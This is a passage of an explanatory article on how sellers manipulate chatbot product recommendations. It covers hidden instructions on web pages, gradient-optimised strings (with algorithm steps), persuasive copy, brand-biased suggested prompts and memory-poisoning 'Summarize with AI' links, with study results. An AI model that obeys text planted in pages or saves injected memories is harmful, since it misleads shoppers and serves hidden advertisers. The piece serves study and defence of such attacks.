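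It seems better to judge the conduct and the answer separately. Disguising who is speaking is an attack on the system even if the answer improves, and a model can give a badly wrong answer when nobody has attacked it. Evidence can show whether an answer about the vaccine, or about a camera that doesn't exist, got worse. With the carbon rules, people may be able to agree only that the conduct was wrong.

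### How models weigh a page against their training

Whether a model passes these tests depends partly on how it weighs a page against what it learned in training. Researchers call the answer that a model gives without any documents its prior. *ClashEval* (2024) examined cases in which either the prior or the supplied document was correct, but not both. Five of the models it tested gave these results:

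| Model in 2024 | Kept its own correct answer | Switched to the document's wrong answer | Accepted the document's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The first two columns of figures cover cases in which the model was right and the document was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse. When the document was wrong, the model gave a third answer in the remaining cases. When the document was right, the model either gave a third answer or kept its own wrong one, which Claude Opus did 4.2% of the time. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents almost equally often, but GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong one about twice as often. So a model can be better at resisting wrong documents without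 ignoring more correct ones.

How much a model should defer depends on how often the documents are wrong. Let w be the share of these disagreements in which the document is at fault. A model that always followed the document would be right in 1 − w of them. GPT-4o would be right in

0.903(1 − w) + 0.327w,

which is the larger figure only if w exceeds about 0.23. For Claude Opus the threshold is about 0.14. If the document is at fault in only one disagreement out of twenty, copying the page gives better answers than either model's caution. Poisoning raises w for the questions that an attacker has chosen, while the rest of the collection stays as trustworthy as before. A model with one fixed level of trust will therefore be too credulous on the poisoned questions or too stubborn on the others. The calculation also assumes that crafted pages sway a model only as often as ClashEval's wrong documents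 did, and an attacker who writes to persuade may do better.

These models are old. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. ClashEval also requires questions with a correct answer, so it is of little use for the carbon rules.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) covers controversial questions. The researchers gave a model two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which one its answer agreed with. They ran each pair in both orders and scored each paragraph by how often the answer agreed with it. They also asked models directly whether they found a paragraph convincing, and the replies correlated little with these scores. An operator who wants to know what changes a chatbot's answers therefore has to test it rather than ask it.

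Later work examines confidence as well as the final answer. *From Evidence to Belief* gave models unreliable evidence that pointed towards the right answer. Accuracy rose, so the models were using the evidence, but their confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable it was. A test that counted only correct answers would have recorded this as a success, even though relying on similar evidence for a wrong answer could have led the models to that answer.

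Two models can also give the same answer now and react very differently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) separates what a model predicts from how much evidence seems to support the prediction. In its experiments, the researchers add 8, 16 or 32 new outcomes to a record of coin tosses and check whether the model predicts heads or tails next. An observer who has seen 5 heads in 10 tosses and one who has seen 50 in 100 both put the chance of heads at 50%. After 16 more tosses with 12 heads, simple counting gives the first observer 17/26, or 65%, and the second 62/116, or 53%. Two chatbots that both call the vaccine safe could differ in the same way, and asking them about it before an attack wouldn't reveal which one would shift more after reading three critical passages.

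### What developers ask of their models

The developers' published norms contain parts of all three tests. On third-party text, they are closest to the source test. When a tool returns instructions, OpenAI wants the model to consider where they came from, and says that a random web page deserves no trust. Anthropic suggests that Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. OpenAI updated its specification on August 18, 2026, and the release notes list clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to questions that assume a planted claim, such as a parent asking why the vaccine causes fatigue.

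Both companies ask for balance on politics. Anthropic wants political answers to be comprehensive, accurate and balanced (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Accuracy and balance can conflict when most of the evidence supports one side. In a separate post, Anthropic reports an automated evaluation of even-handedness with thousands of prompts across hundreds of political stances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic designed the test and makes Claude, but it has released the evaluation for others to rerun.

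McKay writes in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* that, under OpenAI's specification, models should not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives. They may still write one-sided text when the user asks for it, such as a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a message tailored to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group.

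The commercial rules depend on whose products are for sale. OpenAI's models may not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one of the specification's examples, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised to label them, keep them separate and never let them influence answers, according to SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026*. That promise concerns advertisers who pay OpenAI, so it doesn't cover a camera maker that rewrites its own web page to attract chatbots.

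Businesses that build on the models have more freedom. OpenAI says a model should comply if an operator tells it to steer customers towards the operator's own products, without mentioning other stores unprompted or disparaging them. Anthropic similarly asks Claude to follow unexplained instructions if a legitimate business might plausibly give them, but to give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. Shoppers can guess why they see only one store's cameras when they are on that store's website, but they have no such clue when they use an independent-looking "camera adviser" built on the same model.

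## How does text on a web page change which product a model recommends?

A camera maker can try to influence chatbots' recommendations by editing a web page they read. It could add a computed string of nonsense text, a hidden instruction to recommend the camera, or an ordinary sentence calling the camera a bestseller. Nonsense strings produced some of the most striking results in 2024, but when researchers compared the methods under the same conditions in 2026, well-written sales copy usually changed product rankings more.

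### Strings found by calculation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with its parameters can calculate how likely a particular answer is. Kumar and Lakkaraju used this to promote their invented coffee machines. They wanted Llama-2's answer to open with the number 1 and the name of the target machine. Let z₁ … zₘ be the tokens of that opening, s the string added to the target's description, and x everything else in the context. They searched for the string that minimises

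L(s) = −log p(z₁ … zₘ | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | x, s, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁).

The model is more likely to name the target first when L is smaller. The objective covers only the opening words because, once the model has written them, it normally goes on to describe and justify that choice.

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹³⁵ possible strings of 30 tokens, far too many to try. Kumar and Lakkaraju searched with greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that other researchers had developed for jailbreaks. In outline, it works like this:

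1. Fill the string with placeholder tokens.
2. For each position, calculate the gradient of L, which estimates how much L would fall if any other token took that position. Shortlist the tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make a batch of new strings, each with one shortlisted token swapped in at a random position. Run the model on them and keep the string with the lowest L.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times.

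Step 3 checks the real values because a gradient is accurate only for very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one.

With the products in a fixed order, the $199 machine rose from no mention to first place within 100 rounds, while the $89 machine took about 1,000. Llama-2's reply to the request for an affordable machine put the $199 one first and gave the false reason that it was "relatively inexpensive", although the catalogue included machines at $29 and $59.

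These strings look like gibberish, which makes them easy to spot. The usual measure of how odd a text looks is its perplexity. For a text of N tokens w₁ … w_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p comes from some reference language model. If that model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though it had to guess among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text scores low and random text very high. Different reference models give different values, so a perplexity from one paper can't be compared directly with one from another.

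Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, tried to make the strings less conspicuous by adding two terms to the objective:

E(y) = λ₁E_rank(y) + λ₂E_fluency(y) + λ₃E_words(y).

E_rank is the same quantity as L above. E_fluency grows as the text becomes less probable under the model, and E_words penalises giveaway words such as "top", "rank" and "recommend". The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ were 50, 1 and 5.

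StealthRank also searches differently. For each position in the string it keeps a list of scores, one per token in the vocabulary, and these scores can change gradually where a token can't. Each of the 2,000 steps updates the scores ỹ by

ỹ ← ỹ − η∇E(ỹ) + ε.

In this method, called Langevin dynamics, the gradient term moves the scores in the direction that lowers E, and the small random term ε helps the search avoid getting stuck. After the last step, the highest-scoring token at each position goes into the string.

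Tang and colleagues ran both methods on the catalogue of ten coffee machines, with the target at a random place in the list. They used Vicuna-7B as the reference model for perplexity.

| Model making the recommendation | Average rank, token replacement | Average rank, StealthRank | Perplexity, token replacement | Perplexity, StealthRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2,206 | 81 |
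| DeepSeek-7B | 5.7 | 1.1 | 22,223 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.9 | 1.4 | 16,571 | 125 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.7 | 2.2 | 126,937 | 45 |

A product placed at random on a list of ten would have an average rank of 5.5, so the older method may have had no effect on DeepSeek and Vicuna in this test. StealthRank did much better on both measures, but even at a perplexity of 81, some of the successful strings are barely grammatical. People who compared the two kinds of string found StealthRank's more fluent and less suspicious than the older method's, which were gibberish and therefore easy to improve on.

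In tests on coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B, removing the word penalty barely changed the product's average rank, which was 1.1 without it and 1.2 with it. But among the strings that put the product first, the share containing a restricted word rose from 6% to 88%. Without the penalty, the calculation mostly produced advertising language. Part of the reason may be that the starting text came from asking the model for help in getting the product to the top of the list.

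Small changes could also make the strings stop working. In one run, after a single word was changed, the model went from ranking a coffee machine first to not mentioning it.

### Instructions addressed to the model

A seller who can't calculate gradients can put instructions on a web page telling the model what to recommend. Nestaas and colleagues call their version of this a preference manipulation attack. In 2024 they tested it on Bing Copilot, Perplexity and models that choose between plugins. Their 50 test pages covered invented books and news stories as well as cameras, and the hidden messages could be written in tiny white letters.

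In the test with invented and real cameras, Copilot recommended the invented ones 34.0% of the time and the real ones 57.9% of the time when no page carried a message. Adding a message to an invented camera's page raised that camera's rate to 59.4%, while the real cameras' rate stayed at 57.9%. The invented camera could gain without displacing its famous competitors because one answer can recommend several products.

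Copilot always recommended both of two invented cameras until one camera's page contained a hidden message. It was then 2.5 times as likely to recommend that camera as the other. Because Copilot had already recommended the attacker's camera every time, the whole advantage came from Copilot recommending the rival less often.

When the message repeated the shopper's own words, such as a request for the "best camera", the attacker's camera was the only product named in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings. In some cases, greeting the chatbot by name and praising the camera was enough, without any command.

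An attacker can also put the message on somebody else's page. In a test with invented news sites, a message on one page told Copilot to report news only from another page. This worked in at most 25% of runs, compared with 95% to 100% when the message was on the promoted page. It worked best when the message was on the last page the model read. In 80% of the successful cases, Copilot's answer didn't mention the page with the message, so a reader could not have traced the message.

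In the plugin tests, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had to choose a news source. They were up to 7.2 times as likely to choose a plugin with a manipulative description as other news plugins. Moderate praise of the plugin had no effect, but wild accusations against competing providers did, even when the description didn't tell the model to avoid those providers. A filter that looks only for commands would miss such accusations.

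Microsoft added protections to Copilot after Nestaas and colleagues reported their results, and the researchers doubt that anyone could reproduce the exact experiments. The percentages apply to the systems as they were in early 2024.

### What happens when every seller attacks

If hidden messages work, competitors will want to use them too. Nestaas and colleagues argue that this leads to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller does better by using hidden messages whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if none had. The following invented figures show how often a chatbot recommends the cameras of two sellers, A and B.

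| | B leaves its page alone | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves its page alone** | A 80%, B 80% | A 40%, B 95% |
| **A attacks** | A 95%, B 40% | A 55%, B 55% |

If B leaves its page alone, attacking raises A from 80% to 95%. If B attacks, attacking too raises A from 40% to 55%. A gains 15 points either way, and so does B, so both have a reason to attack. But if both do, each ends at 55%, down from 80% when neither attacked.

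The same logic extends to n sellers. Let a(k) be the rate at which the chatbot recommends an attacker when k sellers attack, and b(k) the rate for a seller that doesn't. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if

a(k + 1) > b(k) for every k from 0 to n − 1, and a(n) < b(0).

Under the first condition, joining the attack is always beneficial, however many others have already joined. Under the second, everyone loses when all n attack.

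Nestaas and colleagues invented four book listings, planted messages on none, some or all of the pages, and asked Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of the books. They report that a seller had a reason to plant a message no matter how many others did, but that all four books were recommended less often when every page had one.

The name fits only loosely. In the test with two cameras, Copilot already recommended both every time, so a(1) could not be higher than b(0). The attacker gained only if it wanted to be the sole recommendation, as sellers may well want. When Perplexity recommended just one book, that book's page almost always carried a hidden message.

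The collective loss also depends on how the model reacts to conflicting messages. If a chatbot always named exactly one product and all four sellers attacked, each would still get a quarter of the recommendations on average. They would have wasted some effort but lost no sales. In the experiments, sellers lost because the chatbots recommended fewer products. Claude 3 Opus, running through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it read several such messages. With such a model, the last seller to join may gain nothing, in which case the first condition would fail.

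Claude 3 Opus responded in a similar way to manipulative plugin descriptions. It normally chose a neutral plugin that collected news from many providers. One manipulative description could draw it away from that plugin, but when several plugins had such descriptions, it went back to the neutral one or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin, so developers of the other plugins always had an incentive to use manipulative descriptions, even though it chose their plugins less often overall when they did. An operator could remove the incentive by dropping all pages that carry hidden messages, as long as it could find them reliably.

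### Ordinary sales language

*Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten techniques that sellers commonly use to persuade people also work on models. It reused the invented coffee machines, cameras and books from the earlier experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the target product's description to include a technique, and paraphrased the other nine descriptions so that the target's style wouldn't stand out. Each model then answered a general request for suggestions 100 times, with the products in shuffled order.

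Four of the techniques had fairly consistent effects: saying that many other people have bought the product (social proof), presenting its price as a reduction (discount framing), saying that only a few are left (scarcity), and saying that it is for a select group (exclusivity). The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often each model recommended a coffee machine. Each average covers only the machines with a statistically significant change, and the number in brackets is how many of the ten machines had one.

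| Technique | LLaMA-405b | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | +20.3 (3) | +10.6 (5) | +9.8 (4) | no significant change |
| Discount framing | +19.0 (2) | +12.7 (6) | +37.4 (5) | +10.0 (2) |
| Scarcity | −22.0 (6) | −13.5 (6) | no significant change | −15.0 (1) |
| Exclusivity | −27.8 (9) | −23.9 (7) | −30.1 (9) | −23.7 (10) |

Leaving out some of the machines makes the effects look larger than a typical seller could expect. For example, social proof added an average of 10.6 points for five of the ten machines on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the other five didn't change, the average over all ten was 5.3.

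Social proof worked better when it was stated more bluntly. Marketing experts added one sentence about the machine's popularity to its description and changed nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then recommended each of the ten machines more often, by an average of 25.3 points, as did LLaMA-405b, by an average of 33.0 points.

Scarcity and exclusivity are standard tools for selling to people, so their failure here is surprising. They may have failed because the request was general. If someone just asks for a coffee machine, the model has a reason to leave out one described as meant for connoisseurs or nearly sold out.

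The researchers also compared a fake discount with a real one. They either halved a machine's price without mentioning the cut, or kept the full price and described it as a discount, of about 26% on average. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the real cut added an average of 1.3 points for three machines, while the fake discount added 37.4 points for five. But the shopper hadn't mentioned a budget. In preliminary tests with a price limit in the request, the models tended to sort the products by price and pay little attention to anything else. A shopper who states exact requirements is probably harder to mislead this way.

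Whether the models are wrong to favour popular products depends on where the sales figures come from. A shop's own sales records are some evidence of a camera's quality, but a maker can put any sales figure in its product description, and the models in this experiment saw only the description.

The effects were weaker on real product pages. Social proof significantly changed how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended a laptop for only three of ten laptops listed on Amazon, whose rates rose from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13% and from 12% to 32%. Filandrianos and colleagues point out that real descriptions are longer and already full of sales language, so one more claim makes less difference.

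### Letting a model find the persuasive text

A seller could also use a language model to search for the text that works best. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called CORE. In its main version, a model drafts an argument for ranking the target product first, and the seller adds the draft to the product's description. The seller then queries the chatbot, compares its ranking with the desired one, and has the model revise the draft. These steps repeat until the two rankings are similar enough or the attempts run out. One type of draft reads like a shopper's reasoning about the options, and another reads like a past-tense review, as if by a customer who had bought the product and compared it with others.

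Tests of CORE covered 15 product categories on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. Each model received ten products from Amazon's search results. With the best type of text, the target product came first in 80.3% of trials on average and in the top three in 86.6%. Without CORE, the success rate was 0%.

The baseline was 0% because the researchers always promoted the last of the ten products, and the models mostly kept the order in which they received the list. The jump from 0% to 80% shows that added text can overcome a very bad starting position, but it doesn't mean that a typical product would gain 80 points. A product that already comes first 30% of the time can gain at most 70 points.

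The target product's position may also have helped the attack. Its description was always the last one the model read, and the hidden messages in the news test on Copilot worked best when they came last. Shuffling the product list would show how much position matters.

The review-style text had a perplexity close to that of ordinary product descriptions, while strings found by calculation had perplexities between 1,000 and 2,000 under the same reference model. But a review by an invented customer is still a lie, and shoppers might believe it too.

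### Articles that compare products

Chatbots often rely on comparison articles, whose writers can describe every product on the list and so have more influence than a seller who controls only one page. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces FramingBench, a benchmark that measures how much the wording of such articles affects models' recommendations. The benchmark applies the invariance test, in which only the presentation changes, to seven models, including Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Its articles cover 10 consumer domains, such as food supplements, and use 19 techniques from research on communication and advertising.

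The strongest technique put the chosen product first in 76% of cases, and standard defences against prompt injection did little to prevent it. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* concludes that methods for persuading people also work reliably on models. The results in *Bias Beware* suggest that appeals to scarcity and exclusivity are an exception, at least on the older models tested there.

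We can't tell how much the technique added to reach 76% without knowing how often the same product came first in a neutrally worded article. If five products were equally good, each would come first 20% of the time, and the technique would have added 56 points. If the chosen product was already the favourite, the technique would have added less. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that better models are immune, since GPT-5.4 is much newer than the models in the other experiments described here.

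### The methods on equal terms

The experiments so far used different products, prompts, models and measures, so their percentages can't be compared. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods under the same conditions. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means editing web content so that AI answers mention or favour it. The benchmark has 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, and each of the 729 items serves once as the target. The model ranks the items in each list ten times, in a different shuffled order each time, and the target's score is its median rank.

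The benchmark measures success by the normalised rank gain,

(rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1).

A product that rises from last to first gains 1, and one that stays put gains 0. On a list of ten, a gain of 0.1 is a little less than one place. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, with these results:

| Method | What the attacker needs | Average gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
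| Repeated search using the model's replies | Queries to the model | 0.179 | 24% |
| Rewriting the description in several styles at once | Neither | 0.125 | 22% |
| Adding quotations to the description | Neither | 0.105 | 15% |
| One persuasive passage, with no feedback | Neither | 0.053 | 7% |
| StealthRank | The model's parameters | 0.031 | 10% |
| Token replacement (30 targets only) | The model's parameters | 0.013 | 0% |

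The best-performing method was tree of attacks with pruning. An attacking model writes several sales passages, each passage is tested on the ranking model, and the attacking model then develops the best five further. This process took an average of 74 test rankings per target. The method's lead over the best rewriting style was not statistically significant after correction for the study's many comparisons, and the two performed about equally on GPT-4o-mini.

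The attackers with the most access did worst. They had the model's parameters but didn't know the exact prompt the ranking system would use, so they optimised their strings for a different one and lost most of the effect when the prompt changed. Sales copy doesn't depend on the exact prompt in this way. An attacker who knew the prompt might do much better, and Nimase and colleagues say this still needs testing. But an outsider normally wouldn't know how a shop has set up its assistant.

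The benchmark also shows how much the test conditions matter. The researchers rescored the strings from StealthRank's own software under the benchmark's shared conditions, and the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. On the coffee machines, cameras and books, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03, or from nearly four places on a list of ten to about a quarter of one. The two tests differed in how they formatted the prompt, listed the products, worded the request and handled the order of the list, and the study didn't separate the effects of these differences. Two of StealthRank's authors, Yue Zhao and Xiyang Hu, also worked on the benchmark, so the lower scores didn't come from a rival team.

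No method gained more than 0.07 on that collection, which is about two-thirds of a place. The results in *Bias Beware* imply a similar average gain for the same coffee machines. Social proof moved six of the ten products up by an average of 1.05 places on LLaMA-70b. With no change for the other four, the average over all ten is also about two-thirds of a place.

The gains also varied by model. Rewriting in several styles gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B but only 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, where no method gained more than 0.099. The ranking of the methods varied much less across models than the size of their effects. A seller can expect a technique that works on one model to work on another, but not to the same extent.

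Adding quotations, statistics or citations to a web page helped its product on all four language models. Nimase and colleagues contrast this with *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, which found that features such as scientific references had little effect on how models weighed evidence on controversial questions. A writing style that helps promote a product may therefore do little to make a model accept a contested claim.

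The more effective methods were also harder to filter out. The strings found by calculation raised a description's perplexity by a factor of 1.6 to 9, while the sales copy in the table lowered it. An LLM judge set to flag 6% of unedited descriptions flagged 76% of descriptions with added quotations, but only 31% of descriptions rewritten in several styles.

### From a short list to a live search

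Almost all these tests skip retrieval, because the researchers handed the model a short list that already contained the target. If we ignore products that a model might name from its training alone, then

P(recommended) = P(retrieved) × P(recommended | retrieved).

The tests measure how often a model recommends a product once the search engine has returned its page, but not how often the search engine returns that page. On Copilot, a hidden message raised the recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%. If the search engine returned the maker's page for 5% of relevant questions, the message would raise the overall rate from 1.7% to 3.0%. If it returned the page for 90%, the overall rate would rise from 31% to 53%, which is 18 times as many extra recommendations. Sellers whose pages already rank well can therefore gain most from text like CORE's, rather than the small businesses that Jin and colleagues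 worry are invisible in AI search because their products appear low in the results.

Changing the text can also change whether a search system retrieves the page. GEO-BENCH had no search stage, but it tested a reranker, a smaller model that scores how well each item matches a question. Search systems often use one to narrow down the results before a language model reads them. Adding quotations moved products up on every language model but down by 0.103 on the reranker. In a real system, that edit could remove the page before the language model reads it, even though the model would have ranked the product higher. An opening summary written for AI readers moved products up by 0.288 on the reranker, more than any other method, probably because it restated the type of product and so matched the question more closely.

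Nestaas and colleagues also couldn't control which text Copilot and Perplexity extracted from their pages, so a sentence that changes the model's recommendation when it reads the full description may never reach the model.

Nestaas and colleagues came closest to a live test with an experiment on their own research group. The group has an official website and a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and both appeared in the top five results of a search for the group's web address. The researchers added a footnote to the GitHub page saying that the page was the only reliable source about the group. They then asked chatbots for information about the group without telling them to look at GitHub.

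The test consisted of ten trials on Perplexity with each of three models: its default model, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. The models retrieved the GitHub page in only 23 of the 30 trials, even though it ranked near the top of the results, but all 23 answers repeated the claim in its footnote. GPT-4o's answers never cited the official website. Claude 3 Opus cited it in five out of seven answers, but four of those five warned the reader not to trust the site. The search was for one small group by name, and there were few other pages to contradict the footnote. In a search for the best camera, by contrast, hundreds of shops, magazines and manufacturers compete for a place in the results.

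Short lists are more realistic where there is no open search. A shop's own assistant may choose from ten products in the shop's database, and a model with plugins reads every plugin's description before it picks one. In these settings the seller's text is already in the context, so the results on supplied lists should carry over fairly well, apart from the differences between models and prompts that GEO-BENCH found.

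## How can a suggested prompt or a stored memory favour a brand?

A seller who puts persuasive text on a web page still needs a search engine to return the page. Sellers can avoid this problem by having the shopper send the text to the chatbot. The shopper might copy a ready-made question, or click a button that asks the chatbot to save a note about a company. The text then reaches the model as the user's own message, so it carries more authority than text on a web page would.

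### Questions that favour a brand

Many chatbots suggest questions that users can click instead of writing their own. Websites called prompt libraries publish ready-made prompts, and some services rewrite a user's question to get a better answer. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a provider of such prompts could find wording that looks neutral but makes a model name a chosen brand more often. The provider can only offer the user a prompt, and can't change the model or its system prompt.

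The researchers first tested paraphrased questions. They used ChatGPT to help write 449 questions, each asking for the best product in one of 77 categories, and collected 1,000 answers to each question from each of six small open models. They counted an answer as naming a brand if its first 64 tokens included a word for that brand, such as "MacBook" for Apple. Google's Gemma named Instant Pot in none of its answers to one question about pressure cookers and in all of its answers to another.

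The two questions were about different features, so this result is less alarming than it looks. One stressed cooking performance and durable construction, while the other mentioned cooking presets and a digital display. A shopper who wants presets and a display probably wants an electric cooker, which Instant Pot is known for.

The second method keeps the meaning closer to the original by replacing only a few words with synonyms:

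1. Find the words in the question that have suitable synonyms. Lin and colleagues compiled their own dictionary, because an existing one offered "raw" as a synonym for "newest", and nobody asks for the raw smartphone.
2. List every combination of replacements. If five words have four options each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. One of the real questions had 6,144.
3. Score each version by how likely the model is to name the brand straight away.
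4. Offer the user the version with the best score.

For the score, let T be the set of words that count as naming the brand and x the question. The attacker wants the version with the lowest

ℓ(x) = −log p(the answer begins with a member of T | x).

Here the answer can begin with any word in T, whereas Kumar and Lakkaraju's method for promoting coffee machines aimed for one exact opening. In an invented example, if an answer begins with "Apple" 2% of the time and "MacBook" 1% of the time, ℓ = −log(0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 3.5. If a synonym raises these figures to 5% and 4%, ℓ falls to about 2.4.

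The score is a rough measure, since an answer may name the brand long after its first word. But it takes only one calculation per version, while sampling 1,000 answers to each of 6,144 versions would take about six million answers. The attacker needs the model's token probabilities but not its parameters. Lin and colleagues couldn't get these probabilities for commercial models such as Claude and GPT, so they ran the search on open models.

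### How much the wording changed

On average, the synonyms had very little effect. For brands mentioned in 0.1% to 50% of answers to the original question, that share rose by an average of 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest rise was 78.3 points. With 1,000 answers to each question, chance can't explain a difference that large, but it is the largest from thousands of attempts.

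Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. A camera maker wants to promote one brand in one category, so the average is a better guide to what it can expect. The owner of a prompt library could search hundreds of categories, keep the few questions that work very well, and sell the result to whichever brands benefit.

The method can also reduce mentions of a brand. When Lin and colleagues looked for the wording least likely to produce a brand's name, the largest falls ranged from 10.1 to 98.2 points across the six models. They also tried to raise mentions of chosen answers to questions on societal topics, such as which country won the space race. Mentions rose by an average of 0.26 to 1.68 points, about as little as for brands.

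The researchers tested whether the altered questions also work on a commercial model by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the most successful ones from four of the open models. A one-word change to a question about petrol stations raised mentions of Shell from 10.3% to 57.4% on Gemma, and from 41.7% to 90.1% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gains on an open model and on GPT-3.5 Turbo usually agreed much less, with a correlation below 0.4, but the correlation was 0.86 for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.

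Even the 0.86 correlation needs some caution, because it compares relative gains. A brand that goes from 0.1% to 1% of answers gains 900%, while one that goes from 40% to 90% gains 125%. A few brands with tiny starting rates could have a large effect on the correlation. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from its figures how well the method would work on a current chatbot.

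Lin and colleagues suspect that some words lead models to favour a brand because the word and the brand often appear together in training text. For example, when a question about streaming services included the word "reliable", models almost always recommended Netflix. But they couldn't find such a word in every question that made models favour a brand, so this is at most part of the explanation.

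The attack is cheap. Lin and colleagues put the cost of one calculation on Mistral at about $0.00006, compared with $0.004 to $0.01 for showing someone an advertisement on social media. Their comparison leaves out the search, but scoring all 6,144 versions would still cost only about 37 cents, the price of showing 92 advertisements at the lower rate. At the average gains above, people would have to use the question roughly 4,500 to 21,500 times to produce 92 extra mentions. A popular prompt library might lead to that many uses, and the attacker wouldn't pay for the answers because they would come from the users' own chatbots.

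A user is unlikely to notice the manipulation, because the altered question contains no brand name or instruction. In a user study, participants rated most of the altered questions much like the originals.

### Buttons that ask a chatbot to remember

On February 10, 2026, Microsoft described a cruder method that real companies were already using, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. It exploits the memory feature of assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT, which save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. It works as follows:

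1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, or sends a similar link by email. The link leads to an AI assistant and has a request written into the web address.
2. The user clicks, and the assistant opens with the request already filled in, as though the user had typed it.
3. The request asks for a summary of the page, which the user wanted. It also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or as the best in its field.
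4. If the assistant complies, it saves a note to the user's stored memories.
5. Weeks later, the user asks a related question. The assistant reads the note along with the question and may treat it as the user's own preference.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently confusing companies with prompts.

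All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners could make the buttons with free software, which was marketed with the promise of a presence in AI memory. Search Engine Journal had criticised such buttons before Microsoft's report because the link includes no notice that it will add something to users' ChatGPT memory.

Microsoft counted attempts. It did not report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the note, or how often a later recommendation changed as a result. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. For a click to change a later answer, three more things have to happen:

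P(answer changes | click) = P(note saved | click) × P(note retrieved | saved) × P(answer changes | retrieved).

Microsoft gives no figure for any of these factors, but says the method's effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its count could also be too low, because it covers only links in emails and would miss a button whose link nobody had emailed.

Most of the prompts Microsoft quotes tell the assistant to remember a website as a source, not to recommend a product. The stored memory might make the assistant cite a camera shop's blog more often without changing which camera it ranks first. Other prompts are more direct, and the most aggressive tell the assistant to save whole passages of marketing copy, including product features, in its memory.

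### Tests of planted memories

Two studies from 2026 measured parts of this process, although neither tested the buttons. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid a message in a document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a news article or a legal filing, to try to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. One language model repeatedly rewrote the message, while another explained why earlier versions had failed. For comparison, they also tried a simpler attack that put the false memory into a made-up user review at the end of the document.

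The table gives their results for false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters. For the first two columns, the model itself decided what to save. For the third, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve for a question related to the false memory.

| Model | Saved, optimised message | Saved, simple review | Retrieved for a related question | Affected the conversation once retrieved |
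|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.2% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 3.0% | 94% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 62.4% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 62.8% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 79.0% | 95% | 85% |

GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory but acted on only about half of those it later retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer but acted on more of them. With all stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of unrelated ones. A planted brand preference would therefore seldom come up in unrelated conversations.

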